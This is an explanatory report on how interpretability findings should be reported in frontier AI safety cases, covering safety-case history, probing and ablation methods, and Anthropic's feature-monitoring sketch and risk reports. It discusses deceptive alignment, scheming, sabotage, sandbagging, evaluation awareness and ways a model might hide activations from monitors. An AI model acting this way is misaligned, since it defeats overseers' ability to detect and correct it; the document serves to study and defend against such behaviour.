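# Reporting standards for interpretability evidence in AI safety cases

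## Safety cases, interpretability findings and reporting standards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written them for regulators, especially in the United Kingdom. Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the proposed evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computations as well as its answers.

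Readers of a safety case that cites interpretability evidence need to know how the researchers obtained it, which inputs they used, and which of their checks failed. Medicine has reporting standards that specify what authors must disclose about a study, but interpretability has no agreed equivalent. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists "established reporting practices" among the things interpretability still needs.

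### Origins in regulated industries

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews practice in six British industries and traces the first safety case requirement to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which followed the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Parliament revised the Act in 1965. Other industries followed, usually after disasters of their own. Barrell (1992), then head of the British regulator's offshore safety division, wrote that the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant profoundly influenced British rules for major hazards on land. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and 167 people died. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Railways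 came under a similar rule in 1994, during privatisation, and the Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement standard in 1996.

Safety cases also changed how regulators work. Under the older approach, a regulator set detailed technical requirements and a manufacturer showed that it had met them. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must argue that it has met that goal. This suits technologies that change faster than rules do, which is one reason *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for AI.

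Advocates of safety cases often cite aviation as a precedent. European air traffic bodies use them, but according to Sujan and colleagues, aircraft certification does not require them, and aircraft have extremely low accident rates. The same review found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. Industries adopted them because writing safety reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit.

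A safety case can also do harm. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the inquiry, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers had produced the document without input from the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft, and had left 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, without proper mitigation. He called the result "paper safety". He also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance.

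### Claim, argument and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch an example for a language model open to the public. The objective is to keep the annual risk of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, each stating that the model lacks some dangerous capability. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside experts who tried to draw out harmful behaviour, and forecasts of how much later improvements could add to the model's capabilities. The scope specifies who can use the model, through what interface and with which safeguards, and how much the model may improve before the developer must write a new case. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

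The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on established safety engineering practice in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* to criticise a published AI template in which evidence alone supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. If the evidence is a low score on a set of hacking tasks, someone still has to argue that the tasks cover the attacks that matter and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Each step can have a defeater, a reason to doubt it, such as the possibility that the model performed below its ability during the test. Whoever writes the safety case must answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt.

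Feakins and colleagues also make the broader complaint that most AI proposals concentrate on the moment of release, whereas a case in safety engineering starts with the design and continues until the system leaves service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made over years of development, and tests at the end are only one part of the argument for its safety.

One of the proposals they criticise is Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, on which much later work on AI safety cases builds. It sets out six steps. A developer defines the whole system and the proposed deployment, specifies the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the model. It then divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part alone, and finally assesses the risk from parts acting together.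 For the risk assessments the paper offers four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the model could not do so given the monitoring and restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do so but consistently behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers, at least as credible as human decision-makers, judge the model safe.

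Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more capable, because arguments from inability will stop holding. Their examples include interpretability in both control and trustworthiness arguments. It matters most for trustworthiness, because a model could behave well in tests while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. They judged in 2024 that arguments ruling this out would probably need fundamental research advances.

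### Who writes and who checks

The developer writes the safety case, and other people should examine it. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, a reviewer inside or outside the company assesses the document before it goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. An audit is carried out by an outside party and can examine much more than the document. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as a rigorous check by an independent party of whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and of how well its systems and practices meet relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to non-public material, including model internals and training processes.

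The distinction matters for interpretability evidence because the developer usually chooses which findings to present. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the developer's analyses or try others, but without access they depend on what the developer disclosed in the document. Customers may not have even the document. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and notes that frontier developers do not currently give their customers a safety case for the model itself.

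### What interpretability researchers measure

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse engineering of a neural network as three steps: divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The main methods are easiest to follow on one small task. GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the verb.

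As a language model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers for each word, called its activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations and measure how accurately it predicts some property. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) trained a probe on layer 8 activations to predict whether GPT-2 small would get a sentence wrong. Given one sentence the model got wrong and one it got right, the probe rated the first as more likely to fail about 93% of the time. Such a result shows that the activations contain the information but, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

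A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and researchers measure which inputs make each feature active. In the 24,576-feature dictionary that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, the feature most strongly associated with failure was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only in sentences where John was giving Mary "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those 45 sentences.

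Other methods involve intervening on the model. In ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a component and measure how behaviour changes. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the "keys" feature, accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. If the feature had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen. The probe and the feature were both closely correlated with failure, but neither was evidence of what caused it.

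Activation patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another and measuring how much the output changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task, used a variant that patches only along chosen routes through the network. Wang and colleagues patched activations from sentences with three unrelated names into the Mary-and-John sentences, and looked for attention heads (the components that move information between words) whose replacement made the answer worse. They identified a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out the behaviour, made up of 26 attention heads. Together these heads find the names, discount the one that occurs twice and copy out the other. Researchers judge a circuit by how much of the model's performance remains when they knock out everything else. This one kept 87% of the full model's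 performance, measured by how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. That figure depends on the choice to knock out only attention heads and leave the other kinds of component running.

Steering means adding a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. On this task, a researcher might add a direction associated with "John" and count how often the model then gives the wrong name.

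### Conduct, reporting and grading

Three kinds of standard apply to findings like these. A conduct standard sets out how to run the study. Barez and colleagues propose several such rules, including comparing the ablation of chosen components with that of the same number of random ones, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a computer's random choices. A reporting standard specifies what researchers must disclose, however they ran the study. CONSORT, the checklist for clinical trials, is the best-known example. A grading system helps readers judge how far to believe a claim by placing it on an ordered scale, as GRADE does for medical evidence. The four "AI Assurance Levels" of Brundage and colleagues do something similar for audits. A higher level means that the auditor relied less on trust in the company, and the top two levels are not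 yet feasible.

The "keys" study shows why conduct, reporting and grading need separate treatment. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conducted their analysis well by repeating it with five seeds. They also reported that the "keys" feature ranked first in only one of the five, when they could have published that run alone. Readers can therefore grade two claims differently. They have good reason to believe that the word "keys" badly hurts GPT-2 small on this task, since the failure rate on those sentences stayed between 75% and 93% for every seed. They have very little reason to believe that this particular feature explains the failure, since it ranked first only once.

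Readers also need clear reporting to compare studies. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of their sentences right and described this as within the range of the earlier work, where Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3%. But the 99.3% is how often the model rated the right name above the wrong one, while the 79.7% is how often the first word it produced was exactly the right name. Both papers define their measure, so a careful reader can catch the mismatch, but if either had omitted its definition, the model would have seemed to get worse.

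### Finding a feature and ruling out a behaviour

A research paper can succeed by showing that something exists. For example, a team might report finding a "deception feature", meaning one that is active when the model writes statements it represents as false. A set of good examples and a successful intervention would support that claim. A safety case is more likely to need a claim of absence, that the model will not deceive on any input it receives in use.

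To get from the finding to the safety claim, the developer would have to argue three things that the finding does not support: that the feature is active in all deception, including kinds the researchers never constructed; that no other part of the model can produce deception while the feature is inactive; and that both will remain true for as long as the model is in service.

The names task shows how easily the second of those steps can fail. Wang and colleagues identified the "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the answer, then knocked out all of them at once. Performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. A monitor that watched only the original heads would have detected nothing while the model kept giving the right name. The team added these backup heads to the circuit, then tested whether anything else was missing by removing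 the same parts from the circuit and the full model and comparing their performance. How complete the circuit looked depended on how hard the team searched for failures. The two scores matched well when the parts were chosen at random or by type, but a deliberate search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the scores differ by up to 87% of the model's original score.

A model's behaviour can also change on new inputs. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 0.7% of the original sentences, but in 23% of cases when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time. Clymer and colleagues identify this problem, distribution shift, as one of two main obstacles to trustworthiness arguments. The other is the rare input that triggers catastrophic behaviour but does not appear in testing.

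Behavioural tests alone cannot rule out deception. If testers draw 10,000 prompts at random from real use and see no deception, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a million prompts a day might then give 300 deceptive answers daily. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. They also warn that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind a behaviour. Any safety case that rests on interpretability, such as the one Anthropic sketched in 2024, therefore has to report both what its authors found and how thoroughly they searched for other mechanisms.

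## Proposed safety cases that rest on interpretability

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), published on Anthropic's research blog, contains one of the few detailed attempts to build a safety case on interpretability. It describes three ways a developer might argue that a highly capable model is safe to deploy, and the first relies on reading the model's features. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models by the risk they pose. A model at that level might help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber or biological attack, replicate itself in the real world without human help, or do AI research on its own.

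Grosse's introduction concerns models for which arguments from inability no longer hold. The developer must then argue about what the model will do. This raises what Grosse calls sabotage risk, the possibility that a capable model deliberately undermines the tests and monitoring meant to reveal its behavior. The post was not company policy, and it conceded that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

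### From a feature to an alarm

The developer first trains a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, to obtain a dictionary of the model's features. Some would be of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and should almost never be active in ordinary use. Others would be of medium concern, such as deception, which is alarming only in certain contexts.

Researchers identify the features of high concern by reading an automatically generated description of each feature. They also look for features that become active when they make the model act as if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), either by instructing it to or by disturbing its activations.

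The team then links the features to behaviour. It builds model organisms, which are models with a deliberate flaw, such as "sleeper agents" that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. If a model organism stops committing sabotage when the team ablates a feature, they conclude that the feature helps cause the sabotage. They also steer features to find out whether the model would behave differently if it did not detect that it was being tested.

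Once the model is in use, software monitors the features of high concern. When one becomes active, the developer analyses the whole session in detail. If this happens more than a handful of times, in customer or internal use, the developer goes back to a weaker model.

The developer also checks the whole method by having two teams compete. A red team tries to build a misaligned model organism that can commit sabotage undetected in a particular situation, and a blue team tries to catch it with the interpretability tools.

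The developer would conclude from this that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering the monitor and a detailed analysis of the session. This conclusion covers every route to sabotage, including those nobody has thought of.

The rule for withdrawing the model also implies that false alarms must be very rare. Suppose a service answers a million prompts a day and "a handful" means five. A feature that is wrongly active on one prompt in 100,000 would reach that limit by the middle of the first day. For the model to stay in service for a year, the feature could be wrongly active on no more than about one prompt in 73 million. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to run about 220 million harmless prompts with no activations. A company with a large service could reach that number by replaying old prompts through the new model,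 if its privacy rules allow it.

### Admitted assumptions

Grosse acknowledges that reliable features of high concern may be hard to find, that features may not separate harmful contexts cleanly from harmless ones, and that the model organisms may have become misaligned in a different way from any real model.

The argument also assumes that the model cannot hide from the monitor. If the developer penalised the model in training whenever a deception feature was active, the model could learn to deceive without activating it. As a precaution, developers in the sketches therefore avoid training objectives that use any feature the safety case needs. Without that training signal, a model would have to work out unaided how to control its activations. The post treats this as implausible, but notes that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption.

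One reader proposed testing this assumption with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic had earlier found in one of its models. Researchers could ask a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating that feature as little as possible, then measure how far the activation falls. Repeating this with larger models could show whether the ability to suppress the feature grows with general capability. Developers could then use these measurements, rather than opinion, to support the assumption.

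### Finding a feature that is almost never active

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who had contributed to another proposal, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), asked how researchers would find features of high concern. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs. A feature of high concern is, by definition, almost never active in normal use, so the autoencoder would have almost no examples to learn from.

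He considered several places to look for examples, none of them straightforward:

- The base model, before safety training. Researchers would have to hope that features learned there still applied after the training.
- Transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. Researchers can record the model's activations as it processes them, but the activations may differ when the model is planning harm of its own.
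- Instructions to behave badly. A model fit for release should refuse the most dangerous instructions, so this method cannot supply examples of the worst behaviour.
- Steering with related features. It is unclear how to apply features learned from a steered model to the same model without steering.

Features of medium concern are easier to find because they are often active in harmless settings. For example, a model lies when it plays a shady car salesman or a game such as Mafia. A deception feature learned from those examples might also be active when the model assures a programmer that code with a hidden back door is safe. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to show that such a transfer is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident of it.

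Testing the transfer would require realistic model organisms. Researchers can make a model misbehave by poisoning its training data, but it is much harder to build a realistic model that schemes, meaning it pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. Goldowsky-Dill also mentioned catching the first real schemer and studying it, but he considered this risky.

A reply defending the sketch agreed that finding these features was an open problem and might be impossible. It suggested that developers could instead use circuits or a rule that combines several features. For example, the monitor might raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute a thought to a fictional character are not. This rule would reduce false alarms from fiction, but it would miss a harmful plan if the model happened to represent that plan as a story.

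Another reader pointed out that the argument does not need a sparse autoencoder. A developer could train a probe to recognise catastrophic behaviour, then check that the probe's score is above a threshold whenever a model organism tries to do something bad and below it otherwise. This avoids searching through the autoencoder's dictionary, but the developer still needs examples to train and test the probe.

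### From a model organism to the deployed model

An ablation experiment can show that one model organism needed a feature to commit sabotage in the situations researchers tried, but the safety case depends on the claim that the deployed model never commits sabotage without that feature.

A commenter on the sketch doubted that the experiment could support the claim, because another combination of features might produce sabotage, the dictionary might lack a relevant feature, or the mechanism might not consist of features. The commenter also expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, because more intelligent models would find more ways to commit sabotage. Even GPT-2 small had backup heads for its simple naming task.

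Ablation can also make a feature look more specific than it is. If a feature contributes to planning in general, a model organism without it will fail at sabotage and at many other tasks. Researchers can detect this by measuring performance on ordinary tasks after the ablation.

In a more favourable response to the objection, the author would be more than about 80% confident that the monitor would catch any particular sabotage attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model, provided two conditions held. The feature must be necessary for every instance of sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers must have found it with very little searching through those instances. If each alarm also led to convincing proof of wrongdoing and a shutdown, the risk would fall more than fivefold.

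The limit on searching guards against coincidental matches. If a model organism commits sabotage in ten sessions and not in ten others, a feature that randomly has a 50% chance of being active in any session has about one chance in a million of matching that pattern exactly. In a dictionary of a million such features, researchers should expect about one perfect match by luck. They can expose a chance match by testing the feature on model organisms that were not used in the search.

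The 80% figure could describe two different monitors. The first catches attempts 80% of the time, roughly independently of one another, so a model that tried three times would go undetected with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The second has an 80% chance of working on this model and a 20% chance of never detecting its kind of scheming, so the model would go undetected with probability 20% however many times it tried. Doubt about whether the model organisms resemble the deployed model is a reason to expect the second kind, because a mechanism that evades detection once will probably evade it again.

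For the same reason, the variety of model organisms matters more than their number. Fourteen detections in a row would show, at 95% confidence, a detection rate above 80% if researchers could draw the model organisms at random from all the ways a model might become a saboteur, but nobody knows how to do that.

A fivefold reduction is also small compared with safety-case objectives. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the monitor would reduce this to one in 5,000, whereas the example objective from Buhl and colleagues is one in ten million.

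According to the favourable response, it was unlikely that any feature would meet both conditions, and one that did might cause too many false alarms. Another concern was that the model organisms might coordinate to mislead researchers by routing their sabotage through one feature during tests. This seemed hard for a model at ASL-4, but a developer would have to test for it. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* makes a similar but more general argument that known methods will struggle to provide enough evidence to rule out scheming.

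A developer who adopted this structure would rely on interpretability findings at three points, and would need to report different things at each:

- Discovery of the feature: the size of the dictionary, how many features researchers examined, which inputs made the chosen feature active, and whether they chose it using the same model organisms on which they later tested it.
- Ablation tests: how researchers built each model organism, how many they built, which situations they tried, every case in which sabotage continued without the feature, and how ablation affected ordinary tasks.
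- Monitoring in use: the threshold for an alarm, the number of false alarms on a stated number of harmless prompts, the detection rate on new model organisms, every evasion the red team achieved, and how quickly someone acts on an alarm.

Response speed matters because the feature activates during the session, while the detailed analysis comes afterwards. A model that can do serious damage in a few minutes could set off the alarm and still succeed.

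### A version from safety engineering

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's assessment of a real model exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Feakins and colleagues, who come to AI from safety engineering, have a more basic objection to those exercises because they think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method.

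Part of the justification for AI safety cases is that dangerous industries have long used them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this history gives no reason to trust the result if AI developers leave out the techniques on which those industries rely. They also list the main documents in the field, including Anthropic's sketches, and note that none of the work on alignment safety cases they cite had been formally peer reviewed. Their criticism is fair, but history also gives limited support to their own version, since Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that safety cases make regulation work better.

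They object in particular to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect risks at another. For example, the monitor in Anthropic's interpretability sketch works only if nobody trained the model in a way that taught it to hide, so the evidence about deployment depends on a record of decisions during training. The sketches include a precaution against such training, but a reader of the safety case would also need evidence that the training team followed it.

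Safety engineers begin by listing hazards, but AI developers have not agreed on what belongs on the list. Some proposals count only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that threshold, and who should decide. If a hazard is not on the list, researchers are unlikely to search for or monitor features that correspond to it.

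Feakins and colleagues present their own example in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams how a safety argument's goals, arguments and evidence connect. In 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. The top goal in the example is that an AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact in a stated context. Below it are two hazardous events: the release of information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this helps it keep a different goal to pursue later. Feakins and colleagues cite two published definitions of deceptive alignment, and the developer must choose one.

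The developer then argues that it has controlled the risk of deceptive alignment during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence could include training that makes the model's written reasoning more faithful, monitoring by another model, and human checks on a sample of the monitor's judgements.

In Feakins and colleagues' diagram, interpretability appears in a goal about situational awareness, which here means the model's awareness that someone is evaluating it. The goal is that examining the model's internals has increased understanding of this awareness. The supporting evidence is a finding that fewer than X% of examples indicated awareness, where the developer supplies X.

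Achieving this goal would not by itself control deceptive alignment, because better understanding does not reduce a risk unless someone acts on it. The percentage matters because good behaviour in tests is better evidence of how the model will behave in use if the model rarely knew that it was being tested. The diagram omits that argument, although Feakins and colleagues criticise another AI safety case for placing evidence beneath a claim with no argument between them.

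The missing argument would also affect how to interpret other evidence in the same part of the diagram. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall and reason about written safety rules before it answers. They say it reduces the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the model recognised many of the tests, some of that fall might be due to the model behaving better when it believed it was being tested. A developer could check this by comparing the rate of scheming in examples with and without internal signs that the model recognised the test.

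To fill in X, the developer would have to report how many examples it examined, how it chose them, what it counted as a sign of awareness, and how often its method detects awareness when it is present. Suppose a probe flags 4% of all examples, and wrongly flags 1% of those in which the model is unaware. If it catches 60% of the examples in which the model is aware, the true share of aware examples is about 5%. If it catches only 20%, the true share is about 16%. A reader who saw only the 4% figure could not tell these two cases apart. The developer should also report whether awareness was more common in the most important tests, because an average over many easy tests could hide this.

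### Residual risk and defeaters

Feakins and colleagues use residual risk instead of defeaters. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has tried to remove or reduce a hazard. A named risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The British legal test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to go ahead if reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the reduction was worth.

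In one of Feakins and colleagues' examples, a developer cannot remove everything about dangerous weapons from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment. The feedback training may also make the model more sycophantic, and the risk owner may choose to accept that. The developer documents each step and records in a hazard log which hazards still need action. An interpretability team could use the same log to record, for example, that it has tested a deception feature only in English.

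In the longer version of the paper, Feakins and colleagues use symbols in the diagram to mark claims that carry a separate statement of confidence, and other symbols to mark goals or evidence that the developer has yet to make specific. One confidence statement covers whether the list of hazardous behaviours is complete and relevant. The X in the interpretability evidence similarly shows that a number is still missing, which is more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph that never mentions one.

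A monitor that misses one attempt in five leaves a residual risk that someone can estimate and accept. That estimate may be wrong if the model organisms used to measure the monitor do not resemble the deployed model, and this doubt is a defeater rather than a residual risk.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might deal with defeaters systematically. It applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to the same cyberattack template, which is an inability argument. Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, the paper recommends that people inside and outside the company look for flaws in the argument. The developer may then be able to remove a defeater by changing the system, the safety case or both.

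Developers can rarely investigate every doubt at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking these doubts, or defeaters, by how much each could reduce confidence in the main claim, how badly it could damage the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. For an interpretability finding, for example, researchers may have picked the random seed that gave the clearest feature, which they can check with fairly little work by repeating the analysis with other seeds. The dictionary may also lack a feature for some unfamiliar form of sabotage. That could invalidate the whole argument, but nobody has a reliable way to check it. Ranking by effort alone would put the seed check first and could leave the possibility of a missing feature uninvestigated until after release.

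For each defeater, a report on an interpretability finding would need to state the doubt, the part of the argument it threatens, who raised it, how the researchers investigated it, and what they still do not know. If a developer lists only the defeaters it has resolved, readers cannot judge how many remain.

### Putting a number on confidence

The top claim of a safety case is usually a yes-or-no statement, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A decision-maker also needs to know how confident to be in that claim. Buhl and colleagues mention several existing methods for modelling this uncertainty, and Barrett and colleagues work through one in detail.

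They separate the probability within a claim from the probability that the argument for the claim is sound. Their analogy is a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine all day and has been right 95% of the time when making that prediction. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster and is not part of the forecast. Similarly, a developer can claim that the risk of harm is below some figure and separately state how confident it is in the argument for that claim. Making a weaker claim may increase that confidence.

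A simple calculation shows why both numbers matter. Suppose a developer argues that the annual risk of catastrophe is one in ten million and is 95% confident in the argument. Suppose also that the risk would be one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

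To estimate confidence in the top claim, Barrett and colleagues assign a probability to each claim at the bottom of the argument and combine them in two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities, on the assumption that the claims are independent. The sum of doubts method adds up the chances that each claim is false and subtracts the total from one. This gives a minimum that holds even if the claims are related. They applied both methods to a fragment of the cyberattack case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed about 99.3% in every component. With lower confidence in each component, the total falls quickly:

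| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall, product method | Overall, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

An interpretability finding would sit at the bottom of this structure, as evidence for one of the components. If every component had to hold, a developer who was 80% confident that a feature monitor works on the deployed model could be at most 80% confident in the overall case.

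Barrett and colleagues note that a different structure might help, such as several diverse arguments supporting the same claim. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was. Independence is hard to achieve with interpretability evidence. Two monitors built from the same dictionary would both fail if the dictionary lacked the relevant feature, and two dictionaries tested on the same model organisms could share a different weakness.

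A developer that uses a finding at this point in the argument would therefore need to estimate how likely it is to hold for the deployed model, explain that estimate, and list the other claims that depend on the same data, tools or model organisms. The developer should also say whether a figure such as "80%" is a measured detection rate or a judgement about how likely the measurement is to apply.

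Barrett and colleagues found it hard to obtain credible numbers. They suggest a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their views. Their version replaces the experts with language models, so other people can rerun the process and read the reasoning, which is often impossible with a panel of humans. However, reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and language models with similar training may make the same mistake. This is a particular problem when the question is whether a language model could be concealing something.

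They still think it is worthwhile for a developer to try to estimate its confidence, because doing so tends to reveal weaknesses in the argument. They knew of no standard guidance on how developers of frontier AI should do this. They recommend showing confidence visually where possible to the executives who decide whether to release a model, since they may have little technical background. A diagram could show that one interpretability claim accounts for most of the doubt, which an overall percentage would hide.

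## Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 2024 sketch concerned a model that did not yet exist. The company has since published several reports on the risk of sabotage by its real models, including a pilot in 2025 and two full risk reports in February and August 2026. Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

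Interpretability plays a smaller part in Anthropic's risk reports than in the sketch. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement from them. It combined interpretability with behavioural tests, evidence about training, and experience with earlier models.

### The 2025 pilot

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low but not negligible". It claimed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

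Anthropic's examples of unreliability included mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic and code that called nonexistent functions. A deceptive model could make such mistakes on purpose. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was doing so, partly because the model fitted a trend of gradual improvement across similar models. Without that trend, Anthropic said, it would hope to rely somewhat more on evidence from the model's internals. Interpretability would then matter most for a model very unlike its predecessors, but researchers would also have the least experience of what that model's features mean.

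The pilot did not cover two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both had shown evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic took this as a warning that models might soon be able to subvert its assessments.

### Steering and open-ended investigation in February 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, and repeats the pilot's rating for sabotage. It distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A model with a coherent misaligned goal would pursue it in many situations and try to hide it. A model with context-dependent misalignment would behave badly only in a narrow set of interactions, for example after a trigger that someone planted in its training data.

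Anthropic made three claims against Opus 4.6 having a coherent misaligned goal: the training methods were unlikely to produce one, the alignment assessment had found none, and the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding one from that assessment. Anthropic considered no single claim sufficient. Interpretability mainly supports the last two claims.

Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge in this work. To counter it, researchers derived steering vectors from several sources and used them to inhibit feature activations that could lead Opus 4.6 to believe it was being tested. They ran most of their "load-bearing" evaluations, those the argument most depends on, both with and without the vectors. Steering here changes the test conditions and does not itself detect deception. If the model behaves equally well with the vectors, its results without them become more credible.

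Anthropic also tried to make the tests more realistic. Many used the real instructions and tools of Claude Code, its coding agent, and some followed descriptions of high-stakes work inside the company. Software rejected unrealistic messages and generated new ones. The researchers also drew heavily on records of training and early internal use, where the model was doing real work.

The steering comparison depends on the vectors suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. If they suppress one representation of the test and leave another intact, the model may behave the same way in both conditions, and researchers may wrongly conclude that awareness made no difference. As a positive control, researchers could train a model organism to misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it, then check that the vectors bring out the misbehaviour. They would also need to steer with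 random vectors of the same strength, because any large disturbance to a model's activations can change its behaviour.

The February report's passage on steering gives no figures for how strongly the researchers steered, how far awareness fell or how much behaviour changed. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested, and that this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to cooperate with misuse.

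Separately, interpretability researchers spent "several person-weeks" on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools built on AI agents. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that they would have found any coherent misaligned goal that was active in many kinds of situations. It did not think the investigation likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

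This verdict is more useful than a bare statement that researchers found no hidden goals, because readers learn what the researchers could have missed. Anthropic also acted on it. In the rest of its argument, Anthropic assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare forms of context-dependent misalignment, and relies on monitoring and security to limit the harm. Vending-Bench 2, which does not test alignment, had already revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from the main assessment.

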